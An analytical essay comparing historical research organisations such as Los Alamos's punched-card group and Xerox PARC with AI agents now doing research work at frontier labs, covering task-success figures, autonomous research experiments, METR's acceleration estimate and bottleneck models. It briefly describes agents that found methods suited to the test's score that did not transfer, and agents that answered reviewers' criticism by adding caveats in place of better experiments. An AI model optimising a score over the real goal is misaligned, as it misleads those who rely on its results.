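To choose a design for the implosion bomb, the theorists had to calculate how a shock wave would travel through it. They could not solve the equations exactly, so they needed an enormous amount of step-by-step arithmetic. Los Alamos had about 20 human "computers," mostly women, who worked with desk calculators, and by late 1943 they could not keep up. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) reports that Dana Mitchell, the procurement officer, proposed using IBM's punched-card accounting machines. He had worked at Columbia University, where an astronomer used them for scientific work. Mitchell sat on the laboratory's governing board, so he was there when Bethe raised the problem.

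Before the machines arrived, Feynman and two colleagues tested their procedure on the human computers. One woman only added, another only multiplied, and each passed her result to the next on an index card. Feynman recalls that the same women, using the same calculators, worked far faster this way than when each did every step, and that they matched the speed predicted for the machines. When the machines came, he arranged a race, and the women kept up for about two days before they tired.

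Archer (2021) writes in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* that the punched-card machines reached Los Alamos on 4 April 1944. Naomi Livesay, the only person there with formal training on them, rewired them for each type of operation and supervised the operators, most of whom were soldiers with technical skills. The operators fed a deck of cards through about a dozen machine steps, and each full pass advanced the simulated explosion by a small interval of time. Whenever the shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the operators had to hand the calculation to the human computers, who returned it once the wave had crossed the boundary.

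At first the work went slowly. Feynman blames Stanley Frankel, who had planned the system but became so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. In January 1945 Bethe moved Frankel to another group, and Feynman took over. The Army had never told the operators what their numbers meant, so Feynman got permission to tell them. They began to work at night without supervision and to invent better methods. Feynman says the group had solved three problems in nine months but then solved nine in three months, which is nine times the earlier rate.

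The improvement was smaller by the historians' figures than by Feynman's. Lewis counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, or almost one a month after the machines arrived. Archer counts 12 from April to July 1945, or three a month. The later rate agrees with Feynman's, but the earlier one is more than twice what he remembered, so monthly output rose to between three and four times its earlier level.

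Some of that rise probably had other causes. The operators had a year of practice behind them. Archer thinks Feynman explained the project to them in April 1945, after a month in which they had completed nothing, so output would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. The group was also using multipliers that IBM had built specially for Los Alamos, which reduced the number of manual steps. But it had started using them in November 1944, about five months earlier, so they cannot easily explain an improvement that came in April.

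Archer attributes much of the speed-up to a change in scheduling. Several machines stood idle while a single deck of cards went round the room. The operators gave each problem its own colour of card, which let them run two or three problems at once, each at a different point in the cycle.

The group finished more problems each month, but no single problem took less time. A Los Alamos National Laboratory page credits Feynman with reducing the time for a calculation from three months to less than three weeks, and Lewis also gives about three weeks. Feynman's own story makes these figures doubtful, at least as the usual time from start to finish. When the physicist Robert Christy asked for a result within about a month, Feynman said it was impossible. Christy replied that the group was completing nearly two problems a month, and Feynman explained that each one took much longer because several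 were running together. If three problems are in progress and two finish each month, each takes about a month and a half.

To meet Christy's deadline, the group put everything else aside. A mistake on one card affected its neighbours in the next cycle and then spread further through the deck. The operators had previously gone back and repeated the work, but now they recalculated only about ten cards around the mistake. This small deck went through each cycle faster than the full deck of 50, so it caught up, and they could swap in the corrected cards and finished in time.

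Feynman says that all he had to do was tell the operators what they were working on. His account gives too little credit to the scheduling, and perhaps to the end of Frankel's neglect. Lewis points out that nobody gave the human computers upstairs the same explanation. They would have made a useful comparison if somebody had recorded their output before and after the operators were told.

### Xerox PARC

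Xerox founded its Palo Alto Research Center in 1970 to create "the Office of the Future", according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. Income from copiers let the company pay for research with no immediate use. This goal was also vague enough that the researchers could largely choose their own problems.

Robert Taylor, who built up PARC's computer science laboratory, had funded leading computer researchers while at ARPA, the US defence research agency, in the late 1960s, so he already knew many of the best people. Butler Lampson, whom Taylor recruited, writes that veterans of ARPA's projects formed the core of the laboratory. They shared an idea from that time, that computers could help people think and communicate. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, PARC began with perhaps fewer than 20 people, nine of them from the Berkeley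 Computer Corporation. Like Anthropic's founders, they had worked together before.

Taylor held informal meetings in a room furnished with beanbags, where laboratory members presented new ideas and colleagues criticized them frankly, sometimes brutally. A researcher could learn that a plan was bad before spending a year on it. The members' projects also fitted together. The Alto, a personal computer with a graphical screen, first ran in early 1973, according to IEEE Spectrum's *50 Years Later, We're Still Living in the Xerox Alto's World*. Ethernet connected the Altos to one another and to a laser printer. The researchers used the whole system for their own work, so they quickly found its faults.

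Giving everyone a computer looked extravagant when the memory alone cost so much. Taylor's group correctly expected memory to become cheap and wanted to find out in advance what people could do with it. They could do this only because Xerox was willing to pay for machines it could not yet sell at a reasonable price.

Gary Starkweather worked on the laser printer under two different arrangements at Xerox. He started at the company's research centre in New York State, where his managers discouraged him. He transferred to PARC in 1971 and had a working printer within about a year. His managers were not the only thing that changed, because the move also gave him colleagues whose computers could produce pages worth printing.

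People still argue about whether Xerox wasted PARC's inventions. The company never sold the Alto as an ordinary commercial product, and its successor, the Star, launched in 1981 but was expensive and sold poorly. Apple adopted many of the same ideas, and one of Ethernet's inventors left to found 3Com, which sold networking equipment. But Xerox began selling a large laser printer in 1977 and built a business on it that, by most accounts, repaid the cost of PARC many times over.

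The difference probably had a lot to do with the rest of the company. Xerox already knew how to build, sell and repair large machines that printed on paper, but it had little experience selling computers to office workers. Bell Labs had a factory to make its inventions and a telephone network to use them. PARC was across the country from most of the people at Xerox who would have had to turn the Alto into a product.

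### Learning from successful laboratories

Sometimes the same people achieve much more after the way they are organized changes. Another example began when Shockley left Bell Labs in 1955 to start a semiconductor laboratory, where he hired some of the most talented young scientists in the country. Eight of them found him so hard to work for that they resigned in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor. Within about three years they had developed a new way of manufacturing transistors and a practical integrated circuit. Better recruits can't explain the improvement, but Shockley's management was not the only thing that changed. The eight had also learned a good deal in his laboratory, and they now had a different product and investor.

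It is much harder to tell which features of a famous laboratory made it successful. Suppose that 600 out of 1,000 laboratories hold harsh open meetings like Taylor's, and that the meetings make no difference. If 2% of all laboratories produce a historic invention, 12 of the successful ones will hold such meetings and eight will not. Somebody who studies only those 12 may conclude that open criticism made them successful. To find out whether it helps, they would also need to know about the other 588 laboratories that held the meetings, and nobody has written a book about most of those.

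One such laboratory was Interval Research, which Paul Allen, a founder of Microsoft, and David Liddle, formerly of PARC, set up in Palo Alto in 1992. It had plenty of money, freedom to take on long-term projects and some of PARC's former researchers, but it closed in 2000 without having produced anything like the Alto. Taylor left PARC in 1983 and started a laboratory for the computer maker Digital, and many of his colleagues followed him. They did respected work there, but none of it changed computing as much as their work in the 1970s. Perhaps PARC's timing mattered more than its culture. In 1970 nobody had yet built a good personal computer, and the parts were about to become affordable.

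Talent, money and timing also tend to come together. *A History of Silicon Valley* (Rao, 2013) says many people agree that PARC's secret was its highly talented staff. Bell Labs had a similar advantage, because Robert Millikan, a physicist at the University of Chicago, trained a steady stream of researchers who went to work for the telephone company. They included Kelly and the laboratory's first president, according to Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*. Good researchers want to work where there is money and other good researchers, and a laboratory that has them can raise more money more easily. Because these few laboratories had both the talent and the organization, studying them cannot show how well a laboratory would do with the talent but without the organization.

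The punched-card group is better evidence than the reputation of any whole laboratory, because historians can compare the same group's output before and after the changes. But its problems were well defined, and the finished ones were easy to count. Better scheduling could help the group solve three implosion problems a month, but it could not have helped anyone at Los Alamos see that implosion was worth trying.

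### Workers who can be copied

People who discuss AI often invoke these institutions, especially the Manhattan Project. In November 2024, for example, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop artificial general intelligence. The comparison is a useful reminder that such a programme needs much besides science. The Manhattan Project relied on the uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge as well as the scientists at Los Alamos, and an AI programme would need chips and electricity as well as the best researchers.

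The comparison with these laboratories works less well for a lab staffed by AI agents. Kelly and Taylor worked hard to find a few exceptional people, but a lab with one exceptional AI researcher could run thousands of copies of it. The copies would not resign to start a rival, as Shockley's employees did, or get tired after two days. Much of what made these laboratories special would then require little more than computing time.

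Copies of one model may be worse at work that benefits from different kinds of knowledge. Bardeen, Brattain and Gibney knew different things, and Taylor's meetings were useful because somebody in the room might see a flaw the speaker had missed. A thousand copies have the same training and are likely to overlook many of the same flaws. A lab could give them different information or use several different models, but it would have to deliberately create the variety that Bell Labs got by hiring physicists and chemists.

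A talk like the one Feynman gave the soldiers who ran his calculations may also affect AI agents differently. Part of its effect was to excite the soldiers, which might not matter for an AI system. But Feynman also explained what the numbers meant, so the soldiers could recognize a higher pressure as a bigger explosion and judge for themselves which errors mattered. An agent given only a narrow instruction lacks this information, as the soldiers did before the talk, and a lab can supply it by giving the agent access to the rest of the project.

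The coloured cards are the closest parallel to a large workforce of agents. Running more problems at once let the group finish more of them, but Christy still had to wait for his answer until the operators cleared the room. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million AI researchers similarly measures how much work could be done at once. If each improvement depends on the result of the previous one, the time each takes matters more.

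AI agents make it easier to test how research organizations work. A lab can give copies of the same model the same problem and computing power under two different arrangements, repeat the trial many times, and record which arrangements fail. Feynman could not go back to April 1944 and run the same group again with coloured cards but without the talk.

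## What AI agents now do at each stage of research

Frontier labs gave agents a large share of their research work in 2026, before they knew how best to organize it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on what the agents do. The companies chose what to count and release, but their figures are the most detailed published data on which parts of a lab's work agents can now handle.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's September report had explained some of its methods. An AI classifier judged whether an agent had succeeded from what happened after a researcher gave it a task. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a human would need, and left out those with an uncertain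 outcome. Outcomes are probably uncertain most often when it is hard to tell good work from bad, so these success rates may be too high for research as a whole.

Agents also succeed more often when people help them. In OpenAI's data for the first half of the year, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If an agent needs one correction during a day's work, the researcher may still save most of the day.

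### Running experiments and writing code

OpenAI's agents did best at monitoring training runs, with a success rate of 79%. Their success rate was 35% at launching runs and 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

An agent that monitors a run has a fairly clear job, since it can compare the loss and the state of the machines with what they should be. If most runs are uneventful, an agent can succeed most of the time by correctly reporting that nothing is wrong, so the 79% is a poor guide to how it would handle a serious fault. Launching a run probably gives an agent more chances to fail, because it has to combine the right version of the code with the right data and settings, and one mistake can spoil the run.

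The low rate for inference code is more surprising, because agents are very good at speeding up code in tests. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

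The two results are compatible. In Anthropic's test, the agent works on a small, self-contained program, can time each version quickly, and has an exact measure of improvement. Code that serves a released model has to work with many other systems and with whatever users send it. An agent may write a faster piece of code and still fail the task because the code doesn't work with the rest of the system.

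Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Engineers also still direct and review much of what Claude writes, so the 80% figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the engineering work.

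The code has also improved. Many of Anthropic's staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly as good by June 2026. Claude also reviews proposed changes before engineers merge them. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its website, claude.ai.

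Some of the new work would not have happened without agents. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic probably would not have paid someone to spend four years on this, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour would be misleading.

Anthropic also measures how often its coding agent, Claude Code, succeeds at different kinds of work. Another copy of Claude reads the session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This rate isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's much lower figures, because the two companies count different tasks and use different judges.

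Anthropic calls a problem "open-ended" when the engineer has not specified it clearly and isn't sure what the answer will look like. In one of its examples, Claude traced crashing training jobs to a debugging flag. Everybody knew the goal in that case, even though nobody knew the cause in advance. Deciding what a lab should study next is open-ended in a stronger sense, because the goal itself has to be chosen.

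### Analysing results and choosing ideas

Agents also succeed at research tasks other than coding. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives OpenAI's success rates from August to October as 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Part of the difference may be that people give agents shorter tasks in the first two categories. An agent that analyses an experiment also starts with the results and usually a question, so somebody has already done much of the thinking.

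Researchers delegate far less of the planning. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, high-level planning made up a very small fraction of the tokens, even though agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Token counts understate planning, because a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while its code may take a million tokens. But OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

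For the November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models had come from. According to Infobae, the pre-training researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring said people had supplied every idea they named for both models.

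People may remember their own ideas better than an agent's suggestions, and they may disagree about what counts as a main idea. If an idea did not work until Codex changed it, there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Still, the answers suggest that by late 2026 agents had begun to contribute to the main ideas in at least one area, and that people still supplied most of them.

Anthropic has tried to measure one part of research judgement. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session it found a point where the researcher's choice of next step sent the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work before that point and asked them to propose the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out,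 then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

Anthropic warns that this comparison favors Claude over its researchers, because it picked 129 moments when the researcher's choice could have been better. If it had picked moments when the researcher had a brilliant idea, Claude would presumably have won much less often. The improvement between models is more informative, because the researcher's choices stayed the same while the models changed. With only 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

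Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller decision than choosing the investigation. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's staff think they are still better than agents at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pre-training researcher agreed but was not at all confident that people would stay ahead for long.

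### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that combines many kinds of research work into one number. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Infobae explains, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level request while a human supervises. This matches level 4 on Epoch's scale. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without human supervision.

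The 26% therefore does not mean that Anthropic could continue that share of its research without its staff. It is also not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because OpenAI measures how many of the tasks researchers give to agents are finished by the agents, while Anthropic estimates how much of the company's research as a whole Claude can lead. By OpenAI's measure, a lab could have a high success rate because its researchers delegate only the easiest tenth of their work.

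Anthropic used Claude to make the ratings. A model might overrate its own abilities or miss parts of a job that people don't write down. If it made the same mistakes every month, the rise from February to August would still be good evidence that Claude was doing more.

### Agents with a whole project

Agents that succeed at separate tasks might still fail at a whole project, because somebody has to decide which tasks to do and when to change course. Two experiments in 2026 tested this by giving agents a research problem and letting them work on their own.

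Anthropic published the first in April. Its agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. Researchers want the strong model to do better than its supervisor instead of copying its mistakes.

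Their measure has a floor, which is how well the weak model does by itself, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. In Anthropic's experiment, two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% and designed every experiment themselves. They proposed hypotheses, tested them, and shared findings with other agents working in parallel.

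The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as two people work in a week. Their computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of agent time. The experiment therefore compared unequal amounts of effort, though a lab may care more that it can buy 800 hours of such work so cheaply.

The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases, which is a more serious limitation. Agents with 800 hours and a score to raise may find methods that suit the particular models and data in the test. People who try to raise a score make the same mistake, and the two researchers' methods might not have transferred either. But a lab wants the method for its large models, so the 97% overstates how much of the practical problem the agents had solved. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which let the agents tell after every experiment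 whether they were getting closer.

The second experiment gave agents no such score. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test run by a team based at Princeton, with co-authors at AISI. The team asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. It then gave agents the questions, thousands of dollars for computing and for running the models, and six days to produce a paper. The original researchers reviewed the results. The team calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent shadows a study that people have already done. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The reviewers had also spent months on the same questions.

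The original authors unambiguously rejected both of the agents' papers. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out what went wrong. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. A lack of time or money did not cause the failure, since the agents finished with hours to spare and had spent less than half of their budget for running the models.

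The agents used AI tools to review their own drafts, and these reviews identified many of the problems that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings or continuing with the same unpromising approach, when they could have run a better experiment. Some of the team's members think this happened because the agents lacked creativity, and others think the agents had become locked into their early conclusions.

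Two papers are very little evidence. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the agents'. The team acknowledges that some of its members are known for their position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and it recruited collaborators with other views. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and labs have released stronger models since. An agent also includes software that helps the model keep track of time, money and goals. Better software might have prevented the agents from stopping early, but it is less clear that software alone would have made them give up a bad approach.

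### Work that someone can check

Agents did much better in Anthropic's experiment than in the Princeton team's. The problems, budgets and organizers all differed, so the two experiments alone cannot show why. But the difference fits most of the other evidence, in which agents do well when someone can quickly check whether they have succeeded, and worse when they have to choose the goal or decide what counts as success.

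One reason is that an agent can run a quick check itself. It can try 50 ways of making code faster and keep the best, even if the other 49 are useless. A lab can also use the check to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. Nobody has an equally good way to grade the choice of research question, since it may take years to find out whether the choice was right.

Whether an unreliable agent saves time also depends on how quickly its work can be checked. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If checking takes half an hour and the researcher has to do the task personally whenever the agent fails, the average time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which saves nearly an hour. At March's success rate of 23%, the agent would have saved only about 11 minutes. If checking takes two hours, the average rises to 3.6 hours even with the better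 agent, which is slower than working without it. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

Every stage of research includes some work that is easy to check and some that is hard. An agent can confirm within minutes that the deduplication filter removes the documents it should, but it cannot check that quickly whether the filter improves the main model.

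Anthropic and the Princeton team draw different conclusions from this pattern. Anthropic points out that great new ideas in AI are rare and that researchers make most progress by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never develops good research taste, because people could spend their time choosing directions while Claude does the rest. The Princeton team expects agents to speed up narrow work, such as making AI systems more efficient, but doubts that success on easily checked tasks will lead to explosive progress.

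The disagreement is partly about how much progress comes from changes that a lab can test quickly. Anthropic is surely right that there are a great many. But its own experiment on weak supervision produced an excellent score that did not carry over well to larger models. If that happens often, agents will produce apparent improvements much faster than a lab can verify them.

### Task success and the pace of progress

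A lab's agents can double their success rate without doubling the pace at which its models improve. One reason is that researchers may change which tasks they give the agents. If an agent succeeds at 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers give it equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 40%. If they learn to give it three easy tasks for every hard one, the rate rises to 50%, even though the agent is no better than before. OpenAI warns that changes in what its researchers delegate could explain part of the improvement in its figures. Researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder work, which would lower the success rate.

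The amount of work agents do is an even less direct measure. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous agent activity as one agent-workday. Agents did 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October 2026, up from 0.5 in May. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at some point in the day, and over a tenth had at least 16. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

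An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI reported in September that its agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company had not shown that this produced 3.1 times as much science. OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power. Fortune (2026) adds that a few people seemed comfortable running many agents while most used them more hesitantly, so few people's use is close to the average.

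OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If output were proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% of a team would each have to be about 1.7 times as productive with agents to match the full team without them. The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. These are rough figures from a hypothetical question, and a team that loses 40% of its members may lose less than 40% of its output. But they suggest a much smaller benefit than people report when asked directly how much faster they work.

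Anthropic staff have given far higher estimates. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By October, people using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These later answers came from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

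METR (2026) had raised similar problems in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticized the company's reliance on a staff survey. It cited the survey's small sample, the way the questions were framed, and earlier research in which people had trouble estimating such effects accurately. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how much less time a task takes, and value, meaning what a person's team or leadership would find worth having. An engineer who finishes ten minor tools in the time that one used to take is ten times as fast, but the team may have needed only one of them.

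Between August and October 2026, METR estimated Anthropic's pace of progress from the performance of its models, and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to data on computing and staff, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of it.

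The average employee reported a twelvefold gain, while the models improved about twice as fast. Employees probably overestimated, but the numbers could differ even if every answer were accurate, because people speed up only parts of a process that also has to wait for experiments and decisions. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by contributing on its own.

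The estimate of a doubling depends on several choices. For its main calculation, METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index and found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure had been about 1.7 before it included the newest internal models, thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison.

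Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said that revealing what was driving the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. The benchmarks behind the index also consist mainly of tasks with clear answers, the kind agents do best. If AI helps labs improve their models most on such tasks, the index will rise faster than the models' usefulness for work that is hard to grade.

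OpenAI's models show less sign of acceleration. They have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch estimates for the whole frontier since late 2024. The two versions also use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version. But OpenAI's agents did most of their work after May 2026, so any improvements they found in the autumn may not yet have reached a finished model.

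## How the slowest stage limits the pace of research

Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity from AI, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A simple formula shows how both could be true.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped, because most programs contain some steps that only one processor can do at a time. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

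S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose it takes 100 days to get an idea into a model, and agents do 80 days of that work fifty times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6, and with the other 20 days the process takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast as before. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the process would still take 20 days, so it can't become more than five times as fast unless the other work speeds up too. By the same calculation, Anthropic's two numbers are consistent if AI made staff 12 times as fast at about 55% of the process and didn't change the speed of the rest.

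The formula also gives a reason to expect larger effects as agents speed up more of the work. If they make 90% of the work 50 times as fast, the whole research process becomes 8.5 times as fast, and at 98% it becomes 25 times as fast. Judging AI by the effect of speeding up the first 80% would therefore badly underestimate the effect of speeding up the next 18%.

Amdahl's law describes how long one piece of work takes to pass through every step, but a lab works on many ideas at once. Its stages often have their own staff and machines, and when they do, the lab can't finish more ideas each week than the slowest stage can handle. If researchers test 50 promising changes a week and the people who assemble the recipe for the main training run can assess only ten, speeding up the researchers just makes the queue longer. The lab can shorten the queue by moving some researchers to the slow stage,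 if they can do that work.

### How easily one input replaces another

Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. In practice, a lab short of computing power can have its researchers think harder about which experiments to run. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function. With two equally important inputs, X and Y, it is

F = (½X^ρ + ½Y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

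The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is near zero, the process needs the two inputs in fixed proportion, like cars and steering wheels. When σ is above 1, a producer with enough of one input can manage with very little of the other. When σ equals 1, the formula above doesn't work, and output is the square root of the product XY.

Let X be research labour and Y computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. The table gives the output when labour grows and computing power stays the same.

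| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 5,000 | 2.0 | 71 | about 1,300 |

The first column is Amdahl's law again, with half the work sped up, so output can never quite double. The last row roughly represents a lab with 4,000 researchers gaining the 20 million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could run. Depending on σ, that workforce would make research anywhere from twice to more than a thousand times as productive. The equal weights are only for illustration, and σ itself may change as one input becomes extremely plentiful. But nobody can predict much about the pace of research from an estimate of the number of AI researchers without knowing how well they can make up for scarce computing power.

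### When the quality of the steps multiplies

A badly done step can ruin a project that a slow step would only delay. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 and named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the value of the product depends on the quality of all the steps, multiplied together. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time. If each succeeds 90% of the time, that falls to about 35%.

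*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who does several tasks in a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. In an invented example, a researcher has eight hours for four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Two hours on each gives a product of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over one task and does it at quality 1, half as well as the researcher did. The researcher now has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three, and the product rises to about 19. Automating a task can therefore be worthwhile even when the machine does it worse than the person did.

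A second machine of the same quality, on another task, would bring the product back down to 16. The researcher was doing that task better than before, so handing it over loses more. Gans and Goldfarb therefore say that nobody can work out the value of automation one task at a time. They criticize measures that add up how much of each job a machine could do, because the effect of automation depends on which tasks are left and how the worker uses the time it frees. The share of a lab's research that AI leads, such as Anthropic's 26%, is a limited guide to the lab's speed for the same reason.

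Some of a lab's work fits the O-ring model well. If test questions have leaked into the training text, a thousand careful experiments judged by those questions may all lead to wrong conclusions. The main training run also needs its data, code and hardware to work at the same time. Failures matter less in the search for ideas, because a lab can discard 99 failed experiments and keep the one that worked. Agents that are often wrong can therefore be very useful in the search but dangerous in the main run.

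### Stages that could hold up a lab

OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the important bottlenecks. It also says computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The slowest stage can therefore change as agents improve.

Training data is one possible bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Labs have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which may also work for AI research that can be checked quickly. In a field such as biology, checking a result may require a slow laboratory experiment.

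Evaluation may also become slower as models improve. A lab can test in minutes whether a model can answer a mathematics question, but testing whether it can run a research project for a week may take most of a week. Long training runs cause similar delays. A lab can keep improving an existing model through post-training, or find methods that reach the same level with less training, but Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far either can go.

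### Code review

The best-documented bottleneck so far is human code review. Anthropic describes its review bottleneck as Amdahl's law applied to an organization. The company also had far more new ideas and tools than it could pursue. Anthropic has not published figures on how long changes wait for review, so outsiders can't tell how much the wait slows the company down.

A software company that is not an AI lab has provided much better data. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

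The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

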